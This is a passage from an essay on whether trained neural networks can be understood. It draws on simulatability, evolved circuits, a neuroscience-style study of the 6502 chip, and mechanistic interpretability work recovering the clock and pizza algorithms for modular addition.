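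Levesque also claims that there are no Type 1 books for addition. Once the numbers are too big for a lookup table, any procedure has to break them into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, and he would call that addition however bizarre it looked. He draws a parallel with multiplication. The school method takes on the order of n² steps for two n-digit numbers, but in 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a method that takes on the order of n^1.585. For thousand-digit numbers that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million, and it is still multiplication. Levesque seems right to call these procedures addition and multiplication, but those words describe what a procedure achieves, which is Marr's computational level. A person could recognise from the answers that Karatsuba's method multiplies without knowing why it works.

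### A language model in the book

The person could replace Book B with the weights of a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the person multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per weight. This count leaves out some smaller jobs, such as comparing the current token with earlier ones, but it is the right scale.

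GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights. Producing one token takes about 248 million operations, or two per weight. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation and never slept would need 79 years. Multiplying 0.0371 by −1.482 on paper would take longer than ten seconds.

Recent models are much larger. When the French company Mistral presented Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, Gerke's *Large 4* reported that it had a trillion weights, about 49 billion of them active. At that size, one token takes about 31,000 years by hand. Mistral published the weights later that month, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives the model card's figure of about 52 billion active weights, which would raise the time to about 33,000 years.

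| What he works through | Operations | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Book B, one sheet of twenty numbers | 600 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| GPT-2 small, one token | 248 million | 79 years |
| Mistral Large 4, one token (49 billion active weights) | 98 billion | 31,000 years |

A conversation takes longer, because he also has to run the question's tokens through the weights. With GPT-2 small, a ten-token question and a ten-token reply would take him about 1,500 years. Yet no step would be harder than the ones he did in the first hour. Nearly all of them are multiplications and additions, and he could do the few exceptions, such as exponentials, by reducing them to arithmetic or using a printed table. He can therefore understand every individual step of a system that can write paragraphs.

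### Simulatability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to a prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but no sensible reading of it covers 79 years for one token, so the language model is not simulatable. He adds that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though people often describe rules and trees as interpretable by nature.

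Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the computation it needs for one prediction. In a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, a reader follows one path and can ignore the other branches. Mistral Large 4 does something similar on a much larger scale. According to news.at, it contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step uses only four of them plus one that is always active. The person with the pencil would need about a twentieth of his book for any one token. To understand the model, he would also have to know what the rest of the book was for and why the calculation used those four sub-networks.

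Lipton writes that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can "contemplate" it as a whole, which he then explains as being able to step through its calculations. These are different abilities, since the person with Book B can complete every step in a morning without knowing what to do about a running total that begins with 9. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey, sets a higher standard, requiring that a person be able to explain each part of a simulatable model and reason about the model as a whole. This standard is much closer to global intelligibility, and calculating quickly is not enough to meet it.

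### Faster arithmetic and missing labels

The length of the calculation is the easier obstacle to remove, because a laptop running GPT-2 small can do the 248 million operations for a token in a fraction of a second. The person can also stop the calculation anywhere, read any activation, and rerun the model with one number changed.

The laptop will show him that a certain total came to 0.83, but not what that total measures. Running the calculation a million times faster gives him the same unlabelled numbers sooner. Labels would make even the slow calculation partly understandable. If one total were correctly labelled in the margin as rising when the text is about restaurants, he could begin to explain the model's behaviour in the first of his 79 years.

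Lipton treats this as a separate kind of transparency, decomposability, in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He describes a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed that treatment, asthmatics would have received less of it. A doctor can predict this mistake from a negative weight labelled "asthma", but not from the same weight labelled "input 14", however quickly she can do the sums.

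Labels can also mislead. Lipton notes that a simple model's weight for vaccination may link the vaccine to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The label "vaccination" is accurate either way, but a reader who took the weight for the vaccine's effect would sometimes be badly wrong. Researchers can directly check the label on a number inside a network by changing the number and seeing whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. Even if every label were correct, people would still need a short account of how the labelled parts work together.

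### Kim's objection to the rulebook

A trained model differs so much from the rulebook in Searle's Chinese Room that the thought experiment may no longer be a good guide to it. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Chang-Eop Kim (2026) argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive because it relies on a particular picture of how a computer works. He contrasts it with the trolley problem, which would be just as troubling with a self-driving car. In Searle's picture, a designer wrote a fixed set of rules in advance, and the symbols are related only in the ways those rules state, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other word. In a trained network, related words acquire related patterns of numbers, although no designer wrote those relations down.

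Kim cites a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the 8 × 8 board. Researchers found geographical coordinates inside Llama 2 models, which had trained only on text. When the researchers altered the relevant neurons, the models' reasoning about places changed. Another small network learned to add in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, using a method nobody had given it.

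Part of Kim's contrast between a language model and Searle's rulebook is weaker than it looks. The weights in the person's book do not change while he works through them, so a language model is as static as the rulebook in that respect. Kim also supposes that the rulebook captures none of the world's structure. That is true of three rules about burnt food only in a very strict sense, and Gyges argues that it could not be true of any working book, because a book can only be made small enough by writing facts about Chinese into it. Kim's description fits an impossible lookup table better than a usable rulebook.

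Kim calls the other feature of the picture "internal opacity", meaning that the system in the room has no access to its own processing. It forms no internal states that respond to the kind of content it is handling, and makes no reports that depend on such states, so the man treats a question about feelings the same way as a question about geography. Internal opacity is independent of whether people can understand the system. Schank's restaurant program had no access to its own workings, though its programmers could read every line. A language model might one day describe its own states accurately even if nobody understood its weights.

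Kim has only modest evidence that current models have some of this access, as he acknowledges. In experiments by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers added the pattern for a concept such as "telescopes" to a model's activations and checked whether the model's reports about itself mentioned the concept. The most capable model succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. Song and colleagues tested 21 open-source models in a different way and found no sign that the models' reports reflected their own word probabilities better than a comparable outside model's reports did. Lindsey's researchers needed a pattern for "telescopes" before they could add it, so they had already labeled those numbers themselves, and the model's reports sometimes matched their label.

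Kim does not claim to have refuted Searle or to have shown that language models understand anything. But his argument does remove the programmer in the next room, who knew what the boxes were for and on whom the rulebook story relied. Choi assumes that someone had to understand Chinese to write Searle's rulebook, but nobody wrote a language model's weights, so there may be no notes to ask for. Researchers did find labels such as the Othello board and the map coordinates without notes, in terms that people already had. They found them by comparing the network's activations with boards and maps, rather than by executing its steps. A person in the room running the Othello network by hand would write out a representation of the board many times in his columns of figures and have no reason to suspect that there was a board.

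## Building a system without being able to explain it

People can build a network without being able to explain how it reaches even a single answer. They seem much better placed to explain it than the person with the pencil, who could not explain his book but had got it from somebody else. They decide how to arrange the network, what counts as a good answer and which examples to train it on, and they can record every number that changes during training.

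### A hundred lines of code and sixty million weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand such code in ordinary courses. But the trained network consists of millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know "feels that they grasp how processing in these networks truly works".

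The code for AlexNet, the photograph sorter with more than 60 million weights, reveals little about how it sorts photographs. Its builders knew its architecture, the arrangement of its neurons. The early layers slide small grids of weights across the photograph, later layers combine the results, and the last layer gives each of 1,000 categories a probability. The architecture determines which numbers the computer will multiply and add, but it is the same before training, when the weights are random and the answers are useless.

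The builders also knew the objective, a formula that scores each answer. If a photograph's label is "tabby" and the network gives "tabby" a probability of p, the score, called the loss, is −ln p. The loss is 1.61 when p is 0.2 and 0.11 when p is 0.9, so lower is better. The formula does not depend on how the network arrived at p. A network that recognised tabbies by their stripes would get the same score as one that recognised them by the sofas they sit on, as long as the probabilities matched.

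The learning rule specifies how the computer should change each weight. In its plainest form, it is

new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where the slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased, and η is a small step size that the builders choose. With a slope of 0.5 and an η of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. A builder can therefore explain any single adjustment, because the weight went down at a moment when lowering it would improve the answers. But AlexNet's training involved hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment, and each one depended on the values of all the other weights at the time. Someone could know why a weight moved on every occasion and still not know what its final value contributes.

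The last ingredient was the data, about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Most of the information in the weights comes from these photographs, and people cannot easily pass it on. Lillicrap and Kording note that somebody could read out the contents and label of every image without the listener meaningfully understanding the whole.

These ingredients and the random starting weights determine the result, so a computer could repeat the training and arrive at the same network. But this would only give the builders another copy of the 60 million numbers they already have. If the builders replaced ImageNet with photographs of skin moles, nearly the same code would produce a network with a different procedure, so the code can't explain either procedure.

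### Are the weights too complicated to summarise?

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short account of such a network exists. They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to reduce Go to a few rules, largely without success, and any small set leaves out much that would help a player improve. Networks that classify ImageNet photographs seem closer to Go. Researchers have compressed them, but not readily to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions are no easier to understand.

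Lillicrap and Kording think the reason lies in the world that the networks learn about. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so anything that knows them must store each one separately. A system with human-like knowledge of thousands of kinds of object would have to store an enormous number of facts, and they conclude that such a system would be hard or impossible to compress.

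Lillicrap and Kording's argument is convincing about knowledge but weaker about procedures. A telephone directory is almost impossible to compress, yet anyone can explain how to find a number in it. A network might similarly contain a vast number of details about balloons and a fairly simple method of using them. If so, people could understand the method without memorising the details. Whether trained networks separate the two so neatly is an empirical question, and we cannot answer it by showing that the networks are hard to compress. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, that somebody may prove this impossible, or that only a superhuman AI will manage it.

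For now, Lillicrap and Kording recommend concentrating on the parts of a neural network that people do understand, which are its architecture, objective and learning rule. These fit into a few small equations, and someone who knows them can build variants and apply them to new problems. Lillicrap and Kording think the same may be true of brains. Human DNA contains at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of it redundant, whereas a brain absorbs information from the world for a lifetime. They suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

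Knowing how a network learned meets part of the standard for explaining it. The account is true, it is far shorter than the list of weights, and it can predict some mistakes. Lipton, for example, describes a model that predicts pneumonia patients' risk of death. A doctor who knew that asthmatics had received more aggressive treatment, and that the training rewarded only accurate predictions of death, could have foreseen without looking at the weights that the model would rate asthmatics as low-risk.

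Other mistakes are harder to foresee. Suppose that nearly every boat in the training photographs is on water. A person who knows the training recipe can guess that the network may rely on the water, but relying on the shape of the hull would also have reduced the loss. Knowing the recipe therefore isn't enough to determine whether the network uses the water, the hull, or some mixture of the two. To find out, someone would have to show the trained network a boat on a trailer, or examine its activations.

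For this reason, understanding how a reasoner learned is different from understanding how it reasons. Natural selection explains how kidneys evolved, but a student who knows the theory still needs an anatomy book to learn what a kidney does with salt. Lillicrap and Kording mostly respect this difference, since they claim to understand only how people generate networks. Their view is misleading only if a reader concludes that there is nothing else to understand.

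### A circuit that tells two tones apart

AlexNet's builders at least specified the arithmetic it performs, whereas Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit relies on physical effects that nobody had specified. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment.

He used a chip whose wiring a computer can change, and confined the experiment to a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits determined what every cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

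This would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while the waves take a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat. The circuit therefore had to respond to timing differences around 100,000 times longer than a signal takes to pass through a cell, which many people thought was impossible.

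Thompson's computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. To produce the other 49, the computer chose higher-scoring strings more often as parents, and it usually spliced two parents together and altered two or three bits at random.

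The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever it received. By generation 220 the best one roughly copied its input to its output, and by generation 2,800 its only fault was rapid flickering during the higher tone. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, mostly because each test took five seconds. Thompson was working on another project at the time, and he writes that the experiment "consumed no human time". He had built a working circuit, and his only decisions about its design were the materials, the test and the rules for breeding.

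### Thirty-two cells

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. About half the cells and wires were not on any of these paths. Then a program fixed one randomly chosen cell at a time to a constant 0 or 1, kept it fixed if the circuit still worked, and released it if not. Fixing some cells did too little harm for the program to detect, but the combined damage was obvious once it had fixed them all. In those cases Thompson watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

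Thirty-two cells were necessary. A few of them had no connected path by which they could affect the circuit's output, yet holding their own outputs constant made the circuit perform worse. One was in the corner of the functioning part, and holding its output constant made performance much worse even though that output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Nautilus reported that Thompson had worked out how the circuit functioned, but in this paper he offers both mechanisms only as possibilities.

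The circuit was also less fragile than popular accounts suggest. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that it had been exposed to during the experiment. When he heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the frequencies at which it switched only drifted. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

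Later analysts got much further, but they first encountered a result that seemed impossible. An ordinary logic diagram of the circuit shows several feedback loops, all of which should shut down within 20 billionths of a second whenever the input goes high. The input stays high for 500 millionths of a second in each cycle of the slower wave and 50 millionths in each cycle of the faster one. So the circuit stops changing almost at once and stays that way for the rest of the pulse. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, the output is correct for a pulse of that length.

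The analysts suspected hidden activity, so they measured power consumption, tapped internal signals and built a detector for extremely short pulses, but they found nothing. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced its behaviour. The analysts eventually explained most of what happens after a pulse ends. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse lasted, and two other parts turn that difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie beside the paths of these signals and slightly alter their timing. But the analysts could not say why the oscillation depends on the length of the pulse. They guessed that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses electric charge while everything else is still.

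Peter Hankins feared that a system people do not understand might suddenly fail after a long period of good behaviour. The analysts had not explained how this circuit's timing worked, but they had learned enough to settle that worry. Every high half of the input wave returns the logic to the same fixed state, so trouble is very unlikely to build up over days or weeks.

In Marr's terms, the researchers knew the computational level completely, because Thompson had set the task, and they had recovered much of the algorithm. They still did not understand part of the implementation, in the physics of the silicon. People who study trained networks, by contrast, usually know the implementation but not the algorithm. Thompson's circuit is therefore only a partial guide to AlexNet, although both show that a builder can set a test, select whatever passes it and end up with a machine that the builder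 does not fully understand.

Evolved circuits can be hard to analyze even when they use only conventional electronics. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that the researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had trouble working out how several of their own evolved circuits functioned. According to Thompson, human designers cannot keep track of every electrical interaction in a chip, so they break it into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at larger scales. Software that selects circuits only for their results does not need these restrictions, which may reduce efficiency but produce a design that people can explain.

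### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's knife

The MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I, is a product of those restrictions. A small team designed it over a few years, and engineers understand it at every scale. Undergraduates learn how it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then does something simple, such as adding the numbers in two small internal stores called registers. They also learn how the adder, the unit that does the addition, is built from logic gates, which are made of transistors.

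Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether the methods neuroscientists use to study brains could reveal how a microprocessor works. They had more complete access to the chip than any neuroscientist has had to a brain. Other researchers had dissolved the packaging of some of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. They used this wiring diagram to write a simulator that gave the state of every transistor at every moment and could run real video games. Copying the chip this exactly did not require explaining what each transistor was for, so even a perfect simulation is another example of building a system without being able to explain it.

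Neuroscientists often learn what part of a brain does by studying what happens when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for every transistor, forcing it permanently on and then starting *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. If the simulated machine failed to draw a game's first picture, they counted that game as lost.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
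|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.) A careless reader might conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion "grossly misleading", because no transistor specialises in any game. The transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, and one game may need an operation during startup that another does not. The experiment correctly identifies which transistors each game needs, but it does not explain why the game needs them.

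Other methods did no better. For a small number of transistors, activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording displayed five examples, which they knew had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important, but finding them does not reveal that the chip fetches instructions and carries them out.

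Jonas and Kording had perfect data and a system that people can explain, so neither a lack of data nor the nature of the chip can account for the failure. They blame the methods and describe what might have worked better. An investigator who could choose the chip's code might have made it add numbers repeatedly, and the effects of damaging the chip would then have been interpretable. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

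A team may examine every weight of a trained network, remove its neurons one at a time and still fail to explain it. This failure does not show that the network has no intelligible procedure, since the same team might have failed with the 6502. But the 6502 result also gives no reason to think that a trained network has a hidden design as tidy as the chip's. AlexNet's builders put nothing into its weights comparable to the adders that engineers put into the chip.

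### Would a theory of intelligence help?

Suppose AlexNet labels a photograph of a tabby cat as a fox, and its builders want to know why. They want an explanation of what one network did with one photograph. People who say intelligence is or isn't understandable often have in mind a general theory of how intelligent systems work or learn. The builders could have either the explanation or the theory without the other.

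Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* to what extent efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, rather than from a collection of solutions to special cases. The computer scientist John McCarthy expected something like physics and joked that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". Others have compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each kind of problem.

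Salamon and colleagues cite the separate evolution of complex learning in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates as evidence that intelligence rests on simple principles. Brain size also correlates with intelligence, both among humans and between species, as one might expect if evolution can improve a brain by adding more of the same structures. If intelligence were a list of unrelated tricks, more copies of the same structures would not supply the missing tricks. Some learning algorithms that fit into 100 lines of code would also eventually predict any data source at least as well as any other computable method. However, they need infinite computing power, so they leave open whether a practical method could be as simple.

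They also consider evidence on the other side. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than another across all possible worlds, so a successful learner must depend partly on regularities particular to its own world. They conclude that the evidence weakly favours intelligibility, and hope that, if intelligibility is high enough, people might design powerful systems that are transparent and demonstrably safe.

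Neural networks have since made their question harder to answer. A fairly simple and general learning method works for photographs, language and games, which fits one side of the question, but the systems it produces may be as irregular inside as a collection of special cases. The kind of theory McCarthy hoped for might let people build a different image recogniser that they understood from the start, but it would not explain what went wrong when AlexNet classified the tabby.

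Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bolder case for understanding intelligence in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They give four reasons:

- Scientists and philosophers have often declared something beyond explanation and been wrong. Many once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life.
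- Intelligence has regularities. Much the same genes that gave people brains for chipping handaxes also gave them brains that could invent nuclear reactors.
- Human minds contain structure that science has yet to describe. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, day after day, which suggests that a stable calculation lies behind it.
- There has already been progress. Researchers have precise answers to questions such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and they fully understand Deep Blue, the hand-coded chess computer.

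The first reason is the weakest, because people remember the mysteries scientists have solved better than those they have left alone. The other three support the idea that intelligence has principles to discover, but none of them implies that every intelligent system has a short description. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, writing that a language model may produce the same behaviour for many different reasons, through machinery in a thousand separate places. In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, on the same site, they argue that when AI systems work, "they work for reasons", because their success is too consistent to be luck. That seems right, but there may be too many reasons for a short description.

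They compare a messy mind to a burning log. Chemists understand fire, though nobody can predict which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float off to the west. The comparison shows how a general theory can succeed even when the details are unpredictable, but it makes AlexNet look harder to understand than it is. A log burns only once, whereas the builders can show the network the same tabby a thousand times, erase the tail, change one activation and see whether the answer is still "fox".

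The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks it is a mistake to look for simple contents in minds. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI and describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but those systems later lost to general methods of search and learning that used far more computing power. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because the world is, and that people should build in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity.

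Sutton's history is good evidence about how to build capable systems, but much weaker evidence about whether people can explain them afterwards. The researchers whose methods lost out tried to write down in advance what a system should know, which is harder than describing what a finished system has learned, just as composing a symphony is harder than analysing one. None of his examples is an attempt to explain a trained network, so they don't show that the contents of minds are "irredeemably" complex. If he is right that they are, the tabby's builders may still get an answer, but they should expect it to be long and untidy.

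Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the learning process itself will have a proper theory, which they call "learning mechanics" and model on physics. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can inspect every weight and know the exact rule by which it changes. The theory would mostly describe broad averages, as the theory of gases describes temperature and pressure without following each molecule.

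Researchers already partly understand how networks learn, and can use that understanding to predict things about networks they have not yet built. Measurements show that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as its size, data and computing power increase, although nobody can yet work out the exact rate beforehand. Theorists have also found a way of setting up networks so that the best step size, η, stays nearly the same as the layers get wider, which lets engineers find a good step size on a small network and use it for a large one.

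A theory of averages might predict how often AlexNet will be wrong, but not which photographs it will get wrong or which features of them will cause the errors. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with gases can go much further, because gas molecules are interchangeable, whereas each neuron in a brain may be unique. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning and which aims to recover a network's procedure from its weights and activations.

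Learning mechanics would probably still help the builders more than the other proposals, though indirectly. People who study the insides of networks often assume that a feature, such as "striped fur", corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that only a few features matter for any one photograph. Simon and colleagues hope to establish when such assumptions hold. Jonas and Kording could have searched the 6502 for an adder if they had known that processors have them. A sound theory of learning might give AlexNet's builders a similar idea of what to look for, though they would still have to find it in the weights.

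## A small network whose algorithm was recovered

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of a small network that had learned to add and worked out the procedure it uses. This is probably the strongest evidence that people can understand a learned algorithm as a whole. Nobody had written the algorithm, and the researchers could check their account of it against the numbers inside the network.

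### A clock with 113 hours

Nine hours after five o'clock, it is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which the count starts again whenever it reaches 12. The network adds modulo 113, using the numbers 0 to 112, so the right answer to 100 + 50 is 37.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with a single layer and only about 227,000 weights. Its input is a, b and an equals sign. Each number starts as an arbitrary symbol, so 50 is no closer to 51 than to 7. The first set of weights, called the embedding, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. A mechanism called attention then combines information about a and b at the equals sign, and 512 neurons process the result. The last weights give each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

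There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training questions right but still did badly on the test questions, as it would if it had memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this "grokking". Memorising the training answers could not have produced this jump, so the network must have learned a more general method.

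### Numbers as angles

The network uses angles to add two numbers modulo 113, whereas a programmer would add them and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network's method is easier to follow modulo 7.

If the numbers 0 to 6 are placed around a circle, each a seventh of a turn (51.4°) after the last, then 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The correct answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7 is also 2. Subtracting 7 is unnecessary because a full turn doesn't change a position on a circle.

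The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. To add angles x and y in this form, it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosines for 5 and 4 are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which are the cosine and sine for 2.

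The network still has to choose an answer. If a possible answer c is at angle z, its score is

cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z = cos(x + y − z).

This is 1 when c is at the same angle as the sum, and lower everywhere else.

The numbers can go round the circle in a different order. At frequency k, each number is k/7 of a turn after the last, or k/113 of a turn in the real network. The real network's score for c at that frequency is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where 2π is a full turn in radians. The network adds these scores for several frequencies. The table does the same for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with two frequencies.

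| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency would have been enough here, since the best wrong answers score only 0.62. Modulo 113, however, neighbouring points are only about 3° apart. At k = 1 the nearest wrong answers score 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1, so a tiny error could change the result.

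A different single frequency does not help, because it only rearranges the same 113 points. At frequency 14, the wrong answers that score 0.998 are 8 away from the right answer. But at frequency 35 those answers score −0.990, so adding the two scores rules them out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

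### Does the network really do this?

Many methods would give the same answers, so finding out which one the network uses requires evidence from inside it. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves, to the network's embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were of significant size there, and later parts of the network used five of those six.

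The weights from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, one cosine wave and one sine wave for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers combined the neurons' activations according to these patterns, the results closely followed the cosine and sine of the summed angle, as the two identities require. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

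They also altered the network's numbers to see what would happen:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies improved the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.
- Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would have scored 4.73.
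- Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

Jonas and Kording had also disabled parts of a system, the 6502 microprocessor, but learned very little about how it worked. Nanda and colleagues had an algorithm in mind, so they could predict which removals should matter and why.

Their account also explains the late jump in accuracy. They measured how well the network did at different stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it was memorising. Over the next 8,000, the method based on angles gradually developed, although accuracy on the test questions hardly changed. Weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights during training, finally removed the memorised answers. However,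 Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would come.

Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons' inputs and outputs. The main gap in their explanation was how neurons that only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero could produce the right combination of sines and cosines. Seventy-nine of the neurons also did not fit the simple formulas well.

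### The clock and the pizza

A small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They use the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, which has to multiply cosines and sines. Attention is well suited to this because it scales the information it passes on by amounts that themselves depend on a and b. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in some networks so that a and b always counted equally. These networks learned to add just as accurately, but by a different method, which the researchers call the "pizza".

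A pizza network also puts the numbers round a circle, but then takes the point halfway between a and b. Modulo 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is in the direction 231.4°. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, which is again the position of 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 51.4°, which doubles to 102.9°, also the position of 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the disc, and the network has to determine which pair of slices the midpoint falls in.

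This is difficult when a and b are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The formula for a pizza network's scores multiplies the clock's score by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which is small for such pairs. Modulo 7, for example, a clock gives the answer 2 the same score for 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6, while a pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.90 and 0.22 respectively.

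Someone who knows the method can therefore predict which questions the network is likely to get wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing a pizza network to one of its circles. It answered 32.8% of all questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and with six it reached 100%, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The accuracy of a reduced clock network did not depend on the difference between a and b. Predicting errors like these is a large part of what global intelligibility requires.

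When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Some networks may use a mixture of the two, and many others are harder to classify. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging their numbers in circles. Some arranged them along a line or a twisting curve instead. Zhong and colleagues also found a few signs of the pizza method in non-circular networks, but left the detailed analysis of those networks for later.

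### Rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues had tried every possible input and confirmed that the neurons of a pizza network double the midpoint's angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons do it.

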